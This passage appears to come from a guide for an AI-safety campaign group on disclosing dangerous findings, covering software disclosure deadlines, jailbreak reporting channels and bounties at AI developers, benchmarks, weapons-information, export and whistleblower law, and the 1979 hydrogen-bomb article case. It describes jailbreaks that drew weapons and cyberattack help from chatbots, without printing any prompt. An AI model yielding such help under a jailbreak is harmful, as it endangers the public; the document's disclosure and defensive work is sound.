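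2. Acknowledgement. The vendor confirms that it has the report and checks whether the flaw is real. If the vendor stops answering, some finders give it notice and then publish.
3. Embargo. The finder and the vendor keep the details private for a set period. CERT/CC also informs people it trusts who can contribute to a solution, such as other vendors and outside experts. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, normally tells only the vendor, because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks and slower patches.
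4. Fix. The vendor writes and tests a patch, ideally with the finder's help, since a first patch may be incomplete or introduce another flaw. Users then have to install it.
5. Publication. The finder, the vendor or CERT/CC publishes a description, and the flaw usually gets a number in a public catalogue. CERT/CC credits the finder and includes the vendor's own statement, even if the vendor disagrees with its assessment.

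A campaign group that accuses a chatbot's developer could easily publish the developer's reply too. Readers are more likely to trust an accusation if they can see the reply beside it.

CERT/CC still works to the 45 days it announced in 2000, according to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. Project Zero changed its deadlines in November 2026, as Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains:

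| | CERT/CC | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 45 days after the first report | 90 days after the report, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 |
| No patch by the deadline | Publishes anyway | Publishes anyway |
| Attackers already use the flaw | May publish sooner | Seven days, under a separate Google policy |
| Room for negotiation | Some, with more time for changes to technical standards | Very little, with rare exceptions for hardware |

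### Why set a deadline at all?

For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors decide when a flaw became public. Project Zero (2019) reports that many fixes took over six months and that vendors never fixed some flaws. Slow repairs matter more because other people find the same flaws. Naked Security, a blog by the security company Sophos, describes research in which the share of flaws in Google's Chrome browser that somebody rediscovered rose from 2% in 2009 to 19.1% in 2016. The true rate may be higher, since criminals don't report what they find.

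Vendors mostly met Project Zero's deadlines. By July 2025, 2,131 flaws under its 90-day deadline had been fixed or published, and only 95 of them had become public without a patch. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years. These are Project Zero's own figures, and it had no comparison group. It also acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of reports without deadlines, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying other repairs. A volunteer group without Google's reputation should expect its own deadlines to be less effective.

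There is more independent evidence that publicity speeds up repairs. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010) combined records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after they became public. At any given moment, a vendor that hadn't yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was already public. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than others. The study supports deadlines only indirectly, because it measured the effect of actual disclosure, and a deadline works mostly through the threat of disclosure.

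CERT/CC gives another reason for a deadline. In its experience, researchers who see no responsible way to get a flaw published often feel they have to release it themselves to force the vendor to act. A volunteer who gives a jailbreak to a private committee and hears nothing for months may likewise post it on Discord, so the group should tell whoever reports one when to expect a decision.

### Does full disclosure lead to more attacks?

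In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared flaws that finders had published immediately with flaws that they had first disclosed to a limited group. The data were 2.4 billion alerts from systems that watch for intrusions on the networks of 960 firms, according to the researchers' summary for LSE Business Review. The alerts dated from 2006 and 2007, and Mitra and Ransbotham matched them with a US government database of flaws, according to Bhattacharya's review of the study for a university seminar. The researchers used separate statistical models to estimate how fast attacks spread, how soon a firm was first attacked and how many attacks there were.

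Full disclosure did help attackers. Attacks spread faster and reached more firms, and a firm that had not yet been attacked was more likely to be attacked on any given day. But the total number of attacks was about the same under both methods, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. An earlier analysis, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), found slightly fewer attacks after immediate disclosure.

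Mitra and Ransbotham think attacks ended sooner because firms protected themselves sooner, and attackers moved on once a method stopped working. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the attackers' behaviour. The study also wasn't an experiment, and an alert records an attempted attack, which may have done no damage. Even if the explanation is right, it depends on firms being able to protect themselves. When nobody can install a defence, full disclosure could make attacks start faster without making them end sooner.

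Publishing working attack code seems to aid attackers more than describing the flaw does. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, a study of how companies manage flaws, found that attacks began 98 days earlier on average when somebody released such code before a patch existed. Flaws with public attack code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as others, across six times as many organisations. Some of that difference must arise because people write code for the flaws most worth attacking. Still, the figures give a campaign group more reason to withhold a prompt that exploits a chatbot's weakness than to stay silent about the weakness itself.

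In July 2025, Project Zero introduced a trial of announcing that a flaw exists while still keeping its technical details private (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would name the vendor and the product and give the date of the report and the deadline. Project Zero reasons that attackers learn almost nothing from such an announcement, because all complex software has flaws. This is less true of a chatbot that gives weapons advice, because attackers would learn which chatbot to try.

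### How AI put pressure on the 90 days

Until November 2026, Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gave a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw, then gave users 30 days to install the patch before Project Zero published the details. Project Zero included the extra month on the assumption that attackers would need time to work out the flaw from the patch. Silvanovich writes that language models have cut this time so much that zero is now a reasonable, though imperfect, estimate. Project Zero therefore dropped the extra month and now publishes 90 days after the report, whenever the patch arrives. A flaw fixed on day 83 now becomes public on day 90 instead of day 113. One fixed on day 47 stays private slightly longer than before, until day 90 instead of day 77, but the shorter deadlines of 2027 and 2028 will remove that advantage.

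Finders also report far more flaws than they used to. Silvanovich says Project Zero now finds several a week in products where it once found a few a year. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Google's finding that the flaws AI discovers are more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely on someone else's machine.

The rest of the system has struggled to keep up. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin for security researchers, reported in August that Adobe and Cisco had moved to announcing flaws twice a month because AI was speeding up discovery. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, roughly halved the rewards it pays most outside finders, citing the number of AI-generated reports. The US government's database of flaws had a backlog of more than 27,000 entries by the end of 2025. Mitra and Ransbotham's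 results suggest that such a backlog is dangerous. They found that full disclosure helped attackers more in periods when finders reported many flaws, possibly because attackers took advantage of overstretched defenders.

Vendors warned Project Zero against cutting its deadline all at once. They said that attackers might get details of unfixed flaws while vendors were still improving their procedures. Vendors might also fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones, or decide that they couldn't meet the deadline and stop trying. Project Zero therefore chose to shorten the deadline gradually. CERT/CC disagrees with the eventual 30-day deadline, at least in its written policy. According to that policy, 45 days is already hard for a large organisation and a shorter deadline "won't realistically help the problem".

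The disagreement depends partly on how likely attackers are to find a flaw during the embargo. CERT/CC argues against announcing flaws early when there is no evidence that anybody is exploiting them, whereas Silvanovich thinks AI has made independent discovery much more likely. But AI also makes published details more dangerous. Project Zero used to defend its publications partly by saying that an attacker would need a lot of further work to turn one into a reliable attack, and a capable model can now do much of that work. AI therefore shortens the time that secrecy protects people and also speeds up attacks after publication. Vendors can solve both problems only by repairing flaws faster, which isn't possible for dangers that nobody can repair.

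Volunteers should also avoid adding to the number of bad reports. *Policy Pulse* describes a July census of 53 disclosure policies, none of which banned reports prepared with AI. Of the 16 that mentioned AI-assisted work, 13 allowed it on conditions, usually that a person had checked the report or that the finder could reproduce the flaw. A volunteer who thinks a chatbot has revealed something dangerous could at least have a second person check for obvious mistakes before contacting the developer, without sharing the transcript more widely.

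### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by withholding Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. *Running With Scissors*, the blog that carries *Policy Pulse*, reported that OpenAI launched a similar programme, Daybreak, in May with more than 20 vendors.

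Glasswing resembles an embargo, but an ordinary embargo covers one known flaw, while Anthropic was holding back a general ability to exploit flaws. The public heard about the danger, but only chosen organisations could use the model. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but judged the practical gain in finding them unclear. That slightly weakens the case for Glasswing as a defensive programme, because defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it, although a working exploit can help them decide which repairs are urgent.

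Unlike an ordinary embargo, this one could not end with a patch. The head start lasted only until comparable models reached other people. On 9 June, about two months after the restriction began, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Organisations outside Glasswing therefore had to rely on those safeguards and on whatever the participants had repaired by then.

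### Two security cultures

A software engineer who moved into biosecurity thinks that the culture of computer security has been very good for that field but would be bad for biosecurity. As the engineer describes it, good computer security researchers publish detailed accounts of how they found a flaw, so that others can learn to find similar ones. They break into new systems to show that it can be done, and they release tools that automate the search for flaws. If someone tells them they don't need to know something, they try to find out anyway.

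The comparison fails for biology because biological weaknesses are harder to fix. When someone finds a weakness in software, the vendor can repair it, other programmers can avoid repeating the mistake, and users often have cheap ways to protect themselves. Biology has no vendor that a disclosure deadline could push to release a patch. A specific remedy may take years, a general one may be impossible, and protecting people in the meantime can be extremely expensive.

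The engineer imagines a world full of driverless cars and robot surgeons in which computer security never developed. The machines run on insecure old software, their designers have moved on, and nobody remembers how it works. They have stayed safe only because the people able to attack them have been occupied with other things. If modern security researchers arrived and began publishing flaws, they could cause immense destruction long before anyone learned to make repairs. The engineer believes that biology is in roughly this position, and so accepts the caution of biosecurity specialists, though with some regret, because everyone could make faster progress if they could talk openly about what worried them most.

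The contrast is persuasive for natural immunity, but less so for the rest of biology. When Microsoft's researchers found a weakness in DNA screening software, they could copy the software embargo almost step by step, because that software has vendors. Computer security also has problems that are slow to fix. Project Zero extended its deadline to 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, and CERT/CC allows more time when a repair means changing a technical standard. The field is only a rough guide to what matters for disclosure, which is whether somebody can make a repair and get it to the people at risk. Shevlane and Dafoe identified both of these factors.

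### Where AI findings fall

Findings about AI are spread between the two cultures, according to who could repair the problem:

| Finding | Who could repair it | Could the repair reach everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in ordinary software, found with AI | The software's vendor | Mostly, once users install the patch |
| A jailbreak of a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers | The developer | Yes, for that service |
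| A jailbreak of a model whose weights anyone can download | The developer, but only in future versions | No |
| A general capability, such as skill at hacking | Nobody, on their own | No, because there is no single fault to patch |

The existing disclosure system already covers flaws in ordinary software, and a volunteer who finds one should follow the five stages. The procedure also suits a hosted model quite well, and in one respect better than it suits most software. Attackers can study a vendor's patch to learn what was wrong, but when a developer changes a chatbot on its own computers, outsiders see only that the old prompt has stopped working. Users don't have to install anything, so a developer that acts quickly needs only a short embargo.

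Governments and developers can withdraw a hosted model, which is impossible with a virus or a published genetic sequence. *Running With Scissors* reports that in June 2026 the US government used export controls to recall Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 worldwide, three days after vetted defenders had received it, and lifted the controls about two weeks later.

But blocking a jailbreak is often a less complete repair than correcting a programming error. The model may still have the knowledge that the prompt exposed, and somebody else may extract it with different wording. *Running With Scissors* reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI took only hours to find universal cyber jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of requests. Some jailbreaks also work on several companies' models, so a volunteer who publishes a prompt as soon as one developer has blocked it may be giving users of other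 models a prompt that still works.

This weakens the case for publishing full details after a fix. Project Zero publishes them so that researchers can learn from them and design better defences. Specialists who build safeguards could learn from old jailbreaks too, but a campaign group can send them the wording without publishing it.

Released weights are closer to biology, since no deadline can make a developer fix copies that people have already downloaded. Publishing a jailbreak might persuade the developer to be more careful with its next model, but readers could use the prompt on the current one as long as copies exist. It would be safer to press for better safeguards by publishing the claim that the jailbreak works, without setting a date to release the prompt.

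A developer can't patch a general capability as it would a software flaw, even when the model runs on its own computers. It can refuse dangerous requests or restrict who may use the model, as Anthropic did with Glasswing. But the same skill that helps an attacker break into a network helps a defender test one, and other companies may soon build models that have it. PauseAI would say the remedy is to stop building such models, but only governments could impose that on the whole industry.

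The threat behind a software disclosure deadline doesn't transfer well to campaigning. A researcher who says "fix this within 90 days or I'll publish" is asking for something the vendor can usually do, and if the vendor doesn't, publication gives users a chance to protect themselves. A campaigner who threatened to publish a jailbreak unless a company paused its research would be making a demand that the company couldn't meet by fixing the jailbreak, and strangers would bear the risk if it refused.

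## Where can a volunteer report a dangerous finding, and what does the law allow?

A volunteer who finds a jailbreak of a hosted model should normally tell the developer first. How easy that is depends on the company and the kind of harm. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes what outsiders faced when reporting jailbreaks in August 2026. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks as an independent researcher, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers and governments. They know the reporting channels firsthand, but they also have a stake in improving them.

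### What each company accepts

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic gave outsiders a concrete way to report jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both companies rely on bug bounties, which pay people who find flaws. A researcher must be accepted into the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company then grades the finding against private criteria.

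In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got the model to answer five biology safety questions without triggering moderation. In July OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme that also covers GPT-5.6 and later models, and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

The April agreement covered "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's weapons bounty forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even ones it has already fixed. Agreements this broad cover the claim that safeguards failed as well as the hazardous detail, so a volunteer who signed one might be unable to tell a legislator about the failure, or even to consult the group's own reviewers. It is also unclear whether they could warn another developer whose model had the same weakness. The reward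 is another problem, because $50,000 from an AI company would be a large sum for a group with a budget like PauseAI's. A group should discuss this with a member before the member applies, because the member may not be free to talk afterwards.

Anthropic has different rules for findings about hacking. In June 2026 the US government cut off access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, reportedly because of a jailbreak that unlocked help with cyberattacks. Anthropic then opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform that handles flaw reports for companies, where anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5. The programme pays nothing but requires no non-disclosure agreement. Finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains this openness better than the severity of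 the risk does. Security researchers' long habit of publishing probably helped too.

They also write that a researcher without a place on a bounty has nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak, which is slightly too strong for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes adversarial testing of its models from its formal scope, but invites people to email reports of jailbreaks with enough detail to reproduce them. A volunteer can do this without signing anything, though it is less clear that they would get the policy's other benefits, such as an acknowledgement within three business days. Volunteers should check that a reporting link still works, because Anthropic has closed an older disclosure programme on HackerOne and now sends people to its bug bounty.

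Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work by people from several disciplines, and it relies on reporting tools inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, they found a "thumbs-down" button that produced no acknowledgement and a legal complaint form with no promise of action. Neither had room to describe a jailbreak that works on many requests.

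| Developer and type of finding | Route | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological jailbreaks | Private bounty, by application | Non-disclosure agreement that covers findings as well as prompts |
| Anthropic, weapons jailbreaks | Bounty, by application | Non-disclosure agreement that covers even fixed jailbreaks |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open HackerOne programme | No such agreement, and publication after agreeing the timing |
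| Anthropic, other jailbreaks | Email | No agreement to sign, but no clear promise of a reply |
| Google | Rating button or legal complaint form | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | Email | No stated terms |
| Meta | Outside its disclosure programme | None |

### Flaw reports, FLARE-AI and a clearing house

Researchers have been trying to build a better reporting system since at least 2025. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises a 34-author paper that proposed a standard report form, bounties for a wider range of flaws, legal protection for researchers and a central body to pass reports on. The form has fields for the system, the time, the steps that reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. For a bad answer from a chatbot, it also has a field for how often the answer appears. Recording that frequency would be good practice for campaigners,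 because a chatbot that gives weapons advice once in 200 attempts is a different problem from one that gives it every time.

Under a legal safe harbour, a developer publishes rules for good-faith research and promises not to take legal action against people who follow them. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a proposal that would also protect researchers from punitive account bans. Shayne Longpre, one of its lead authors, complained there that people either emailed flaws to developers and heard nothing more, or shamed the company on social media, and that neither ensured a fix.

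*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and public databases. Only three let people report anonymously: Anthropic's HackerOne programme, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI. Nine provided for public disclosure. The forms had between seven and 53 boxes. The paper also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw probably affects several models.

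The tool they built to deal with this is also called FLARE-AI. A user fills in as few as six boxes and can send the report to several developers, coordinators and databases at once, or download it. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the tool connects to the system CERT/CC uses for software flaws. CERT/CC specialists review a report and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. A volunteer who can't tell which developers share a weakness could therefore leave that question to CERT/CC.

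*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the tool in July as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. The tool automatically selects likely recipients, which can include public incident databases. That suits a report of biased answers, but a volunteer with a working jailbreak should remove every recipient that doesn't need the prompt. The safest use for now may be to download the report and send it to one developer or coordinator.

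Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a permanent clearing house that would check submitters' identities, grade jailbreaks on a common scale, tell affected developers and governments at the same time, and set a limited embargo. Afterwards it would credit and pay the finder and publish statistics on how long repairs took. Until it exists, they ask companies to narrow their non-disclosure agreements so that these cover full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline. An open group needs to separate claims from hazardous detail in almost exactly the same way.

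Parts of this exist already. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an information-sharing agreement among members that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies on a scale for scoring jailbreaks. It would measure how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to weaponise and how easy it is to discover. But the companies are writing the scale themselves, and according to the essay, developers have reasons to understate the severity of their own failures.

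### Findings that are not a single fault

A better reporting channel helps only if a developer can fix the problem. Repairs to machine-learning systems are often only partial, so an older report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advised people disclosing such flaws to emphasise ways of reducing the harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more hopeful and say some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

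MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has a more basic objection to copying the software model. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) point out that a benchmark publicly compares systems, while an ordinary vulnerability report describes one defect, so for a benchmark there is no patch after which the withheld details can be published. Publishing the test prompts after a repair would help attackers and spoil the test, because developers could train their models to pass it.

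The benchmark tested eight open-weight models with known jailbreaks. On average, 11.08% of answers to ordinary harmful requests were unsafe, rising to 18.65% with jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues published these averages, each system's overall grade and the results for each type of harm across all systems. They withheld the prompts and code from the public but let approved auditors and researchers examine them. They treated each release as irreversible and judged it by the worst harm it could realistically cause rather than the typical harm.

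They also withheld each system's score on each type of harm, such as weapons, because they could not yet give reliable margins of error. Their automated judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe, and each type of harm had only 24 starting prompts. A campaign group that wants to name the worst chatbot for weapons advice will usually have far less evidence than that. If it has tested several models, its results are more like a benchmark than a bug report, so it needs to decide how much detail it could leave public permanently, which a 90-day deadline does not settle. Canadian government guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, similarly advises evaluators to explain their methods and uncertainty but to withhold details that could enable misuse.

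### When nobody answers

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak. The report included screenshots of several harmful answers and redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of being sued discourages developers from answering. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company's records of its models' dangers might later help prove it was negligent. Such fear might explain the silence, but so might an understaffed safety team, and outsiders can't tell which. Gleave's experience suggests that professional standing has limited influence. Developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are and don't promise to act on them.

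A volunteer who hears nothing could try a second address at the company, and then somebody who knows a person on the safety team. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have found such personal contacts necessary. Volunteers will rarely have them, but a group might. The first message can state the claim without the prompt and offer the rest once a named person replies, so that a working jailbreak isn't left in an inbox that nobody seems to manage.

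The volunteer would next contact CERT/CC or another coordinator. CERT/CC's deadline for publishing applies even if there is no patch, so before handing over any hazardous detail, the volunteer should ask how much CERT/CC would publish.

If those attempts fail, the group can publish the claim and say when it tried to report it. Barton-Cooper did much the same in an essay published ten months after emailing xAI. The essay gives the company, the date, the general type of weapon and the automated reply, but no prompt. An open group should keep a dated log of its attempts so that it can document them in the same way, but it needn't wait ten months to publish.

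When a developer doesn't respond to a report, the case for saying publicly that the flaw exists gets stronger, because public pressure may be the only way left to get it fixed. Publishing the prompt itself becomes harder to justify, because it probably still works. Volunteers are likely to be more tempted to publish it, since being ignored makes people want to prove they were right.

### Laws on weapons information

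A volunteer can break the law without posting anything. Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Prosecutors don't have to show that the person supported terrorism. Since 2019 the offence has also covered viewing such information online, and the maximum sentence is 15 years.

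In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held in *R v G* and *R v J* that the information must by its nature offer practical help to terrorists. An ordinary train timetable would therefore not count, but a chatbot transcript that gives real instructions for a bomb easily could.

A person with a "reasonable excuse" has a defence. The Act gives three examples, though other excuses are possible: not knowing and having no reason to believe that the document contained such information, working as a journalist, and doing academic research. Once a defendant produces enough evidence of an excuse, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. In 2017 a jury acquitted a student who had printed parts of a bomb-making manual for a university role-playing exercise. But the excuse must be objectively reasonable, and the House of Lords rejected the explanation of a prisoner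 who had gathered material on explosives to provoke the guards.

Courts have not tested whether a campaigner who keeps a transcript to expose a chatbot's failure has a reasonable excuse. Someone who promptly sent it to the developer and deleted their own copy would have a better argument than someone who kept it in a shared folder for a year. Each reviewer who opens the file also needs an excuse. A British volunteer who posts an answer in a busy Discord channel to ask whether it looks dangerous may therefore expose other British members to prosecution, as well as spreading the answer.

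The main US federal law on this subject depends heavily on what a person intends or knows. Title 18, section 842(p) of the US Code covers teaching someone to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, and distributing information about how to do so, "in whole or in part". This is a crime only if the speaker either intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or gives it to a particular person knowing that the person intends to use it that way. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

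The section has no separate defence for research or journalism, because a person without that intent or knowledge hasn't committed the offence. A volunteer who publishes a transcript only to warn the public should therefore fall outside it, even if publishing is unwise. The second situation matters more on an open server, where a member who answers technical questions from someone who has talked about bombing a company's office could be in serious trouble. Some defendants have pleaded guilty, including a US soldier who distributed bomb-making instructions online, so judges have had few chances to explore the section's limits. Courts have not tested whether a jailbreak prompt counts as information about making a weapon when the instructions appear only in the model's answer.

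Sexual images of children need a stricter rule. Longpre and colleagues warn that possessing or submitting such images may be illegal, whatever the person's motive and even if the images are synthetic. Of the 12 reporting systems they compared, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this. FLARE-AI asks about such material at the start, does not accept it, and directs people to the proper authorities. A volunteer whose test of an image generator produces such an image should not take a screenshot or forward it to a reviewer. They should contact a specialist hotline, such as the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain or the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States.

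### Sending technical detail abroad

Export controls are written mainly for goods with both civilian and military uses, but they also cover the technical information needed to make those goods. Under the EU's dual-use regulation, emailing controlled information to somebody outside the EU counts as an export, and so does putting it online where people outside the EU can get it. The regulation exempts information already in the public domain and basic scientific research, defined as work that seeks new knowledge and isn't mainly directed at a practical aim.

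The best-known dispute about these exemptions took place in the Netherlands, where PauseAI is legally based. In 2012 the Dutch government told Ron Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his H5N1 paper to *Science* in the United States. He applied under protest and received one. His employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the requirement in court, arguing that the paper was basic research and relied on methods that were already public.

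In 2013 a district court sided with the government, reasoning that the research exemption didn't apply because making the virus spread through the air was a practical aim. In 2015 an appeal court set that judgment aside on procedural grounds without deciding whether Fouchier had needed a licence. Dutch law therefore still doesn't settle whether a scientist needs a licence to publish new findings of this kind. A volunteer has a weaker claim to the exemption than Fouchier, because testing a chatbot for weapons advice doesn't look much like basic science.

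US commercial export rules are more lenient about publication and generally exclude information that anyone can get without restriction, including material on a public website. Sending unpublished controlled information to one foreign expert may need a licence, while posting it for the whole world may not, so the rules can favour the more dangerous choice. A group that wants an expert to check biological detail should look first for one in the same country as the volunteer, although showing it to a foreign national within the United States can also count as an export.

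Most findings will not raise an export control problem, because the controls apply only to specified technologies. A general statement that a model gave useful advice about a pathogen reveals none of them. Nobody has tested whether a chatbot's answer is already "in the public domain" if any customer could get it by using a jailbreak, but not otherwise.

### Terms of use and safe harbours

Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that trying to get harmful answers out of a model breaks developers' usage policies. The developer would most likely close the volunteer's account, but could also sue for breach of contract. Volunteers sometimes fear prosecution under anti-hacking laws as well.

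In the United States, that last fear is probably exaggerated. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone with permission to use part of a computer system doesn't commit a federal hacking offence just by using it for a forbidden purpose. The court left open whether written terms alone can put part of a system off limits. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. It can change that policy, though, and it's unclear whether a jailbreak that produces weapons advice counts as a security flaw. Other countries have their own hacking laws.

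A company's safe harbour would settle part of the legal question. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who research and disclose vulnerabilities in line with its policy, but model testing is formally outside the policy's scope, so a jailbreaker can't be sure of protection. Anthropic also decides for itself whether a person acted in good faith. It requires reports to be unconditional, so a campaigner who used a jailbreak as a threat would lose protection.

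Longpre and Appel addressed their safe harbour proposal to companies, which can give up their own legal claims but can't bind prosecutors or create a defence to a crime. A volunteer who followed a developer's rules perfectly could therefore still have to explain a bomb-making transcript to the British police.

### Insiders who approach a group

An employee with an alarming test result may prefer to tell a campaign group, especially if they know someone in it, but whistleblower laws mostly encourage telling a government office instead.

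California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a breach of the Act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe the breach or danger exists, and must report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or an appropriate person inside the company. Reports to a campaign group aren't covered. US trade secrets law similarly gives people immunity for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law, but not for revealing it to activists.

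European law is more permissive. The EU's whistleblower directive protects workers who report breaches of certain EU laws, and the EU's AI Act extended that protection to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers people who go public after reporting to the authorities and seeing no suitable action, normally within three months. It also covers those who go public first because they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. A separate EU directive on trade secrets protects people who reveal wrongdoing in order to protect the general public interest, and it might also help the group that receives a leak.

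British law can protect a worker who goes outside the company and the official bodies, but it sets more conditions. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and must not act for personal gain. In most cases they must also have reported it already, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. The disclosure must be reasonable in the circumstances, and a tribunal will consider who received it. A confidential conversation with one named person would be much easier to defend than a post on a public server. Workers lose protection if making the disclosure is an offence.

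All these laws work best when the employee can point to a breach of a rule or a recognisable danger to the public. An unpublished result showing that a model is unexpectedly capable may not show either. It is also untested whether a private message to a campaign group counts as "public disclosure" under the EU directive. The directive protects people who help a whistleblower in a work-related context, but this probably excludes most volunteers.

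A group can help an insider without taking the files. It can explain that the law may protect a report to a regulator even where it wouldn't protect a leak to campaigners, and put the insider in touch with an employment lawyer before they send anything. If the files arrive unasked, the person who opens them should stop other members from copying them and get separate legal advice for the group, because the insider's lawyer can't represent both.

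## How have campaigners proved a danger, with and without the details?

Long before AI, campaigners had to weigh proving a danger against the risk of spreading it. One of the best-documented cases is the hydrogen bomb article that *The Progressive* published in 1979.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, worked out the bomb's basic design from sources he said were unclassified. He wanted ordinary citizens to have informed opinions about nuclear weapons. His editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that government secrecy was oppressive and didn't work. The details were themselves evidence for Knoll's argument, because if a freelance writer could find them, secrecy was failing.

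The dispute began when the magazine sent a draft to the Department of Energy in February and asked it to verify the technical content, as the federal judge Robert Warren recorded in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). Officials replied that parts of the article were secret by law and offered to help rewrite them so that the rest could appear. The magazine declined, and the government sued.

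Warren didn't think anyone could use the article to build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, since that takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He could find "no plausible reason why the public needs to know the technical details" to debate nuclear weapons. He also pointed to a "disparity of risk", because a later court can correct a mistaken ban on publication but nobody can undo a nuclear war.

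The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research and advocacy group whose members included half of America's Nobel laureates, urged the magazine to recognise the damage it might do to arms control and press freedom. It also asked the judge, Warren, to give the two sides a last chance to settle. He offered them ten days to discuss specific cuts with two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a senior lawyer. At least one side did not accept, and on 26 March Warren banned publication of the disputed parts.

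The ban collapsed within months, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)* recounts. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator, identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Then Charles Hansen, a private citizen, set out the secret in a letter to another senator, and a newspaper printed that too. The government stopped trying to block Morland's article, and the magazine published it in November. The House Government Operations Committee reported that under the final settlement of September 1980, nobody would face prosecution, but the defendants had to pay about $250,000 in legal costs.

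The Argonne physicists, who helped to defeat the ban, later wrote a book about the case. According to Bagdikian, in *Beyond the H-bomb case*, they were apparently not sure they would have raised the issues in the same way as the magazine. The historian Alex Wellerstein is more impressed by Morland and Hansen, and thinks their defiance mattered more than conventional attempts at reform.

Steven Aftergood, who ran the Federation of American Scientists' project on government secrecy, disagrees in a review of Wellerstein's book for the federation. He points to Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary who in the 1990s released a full list of US nuclear tests and the size of the country's stocks of weapons material. Environmentalists, arms controllers and historians had each asked for different facts. He adds that there was some classified technical data that nobody wanted or that everyone agreed officials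 should withhold.

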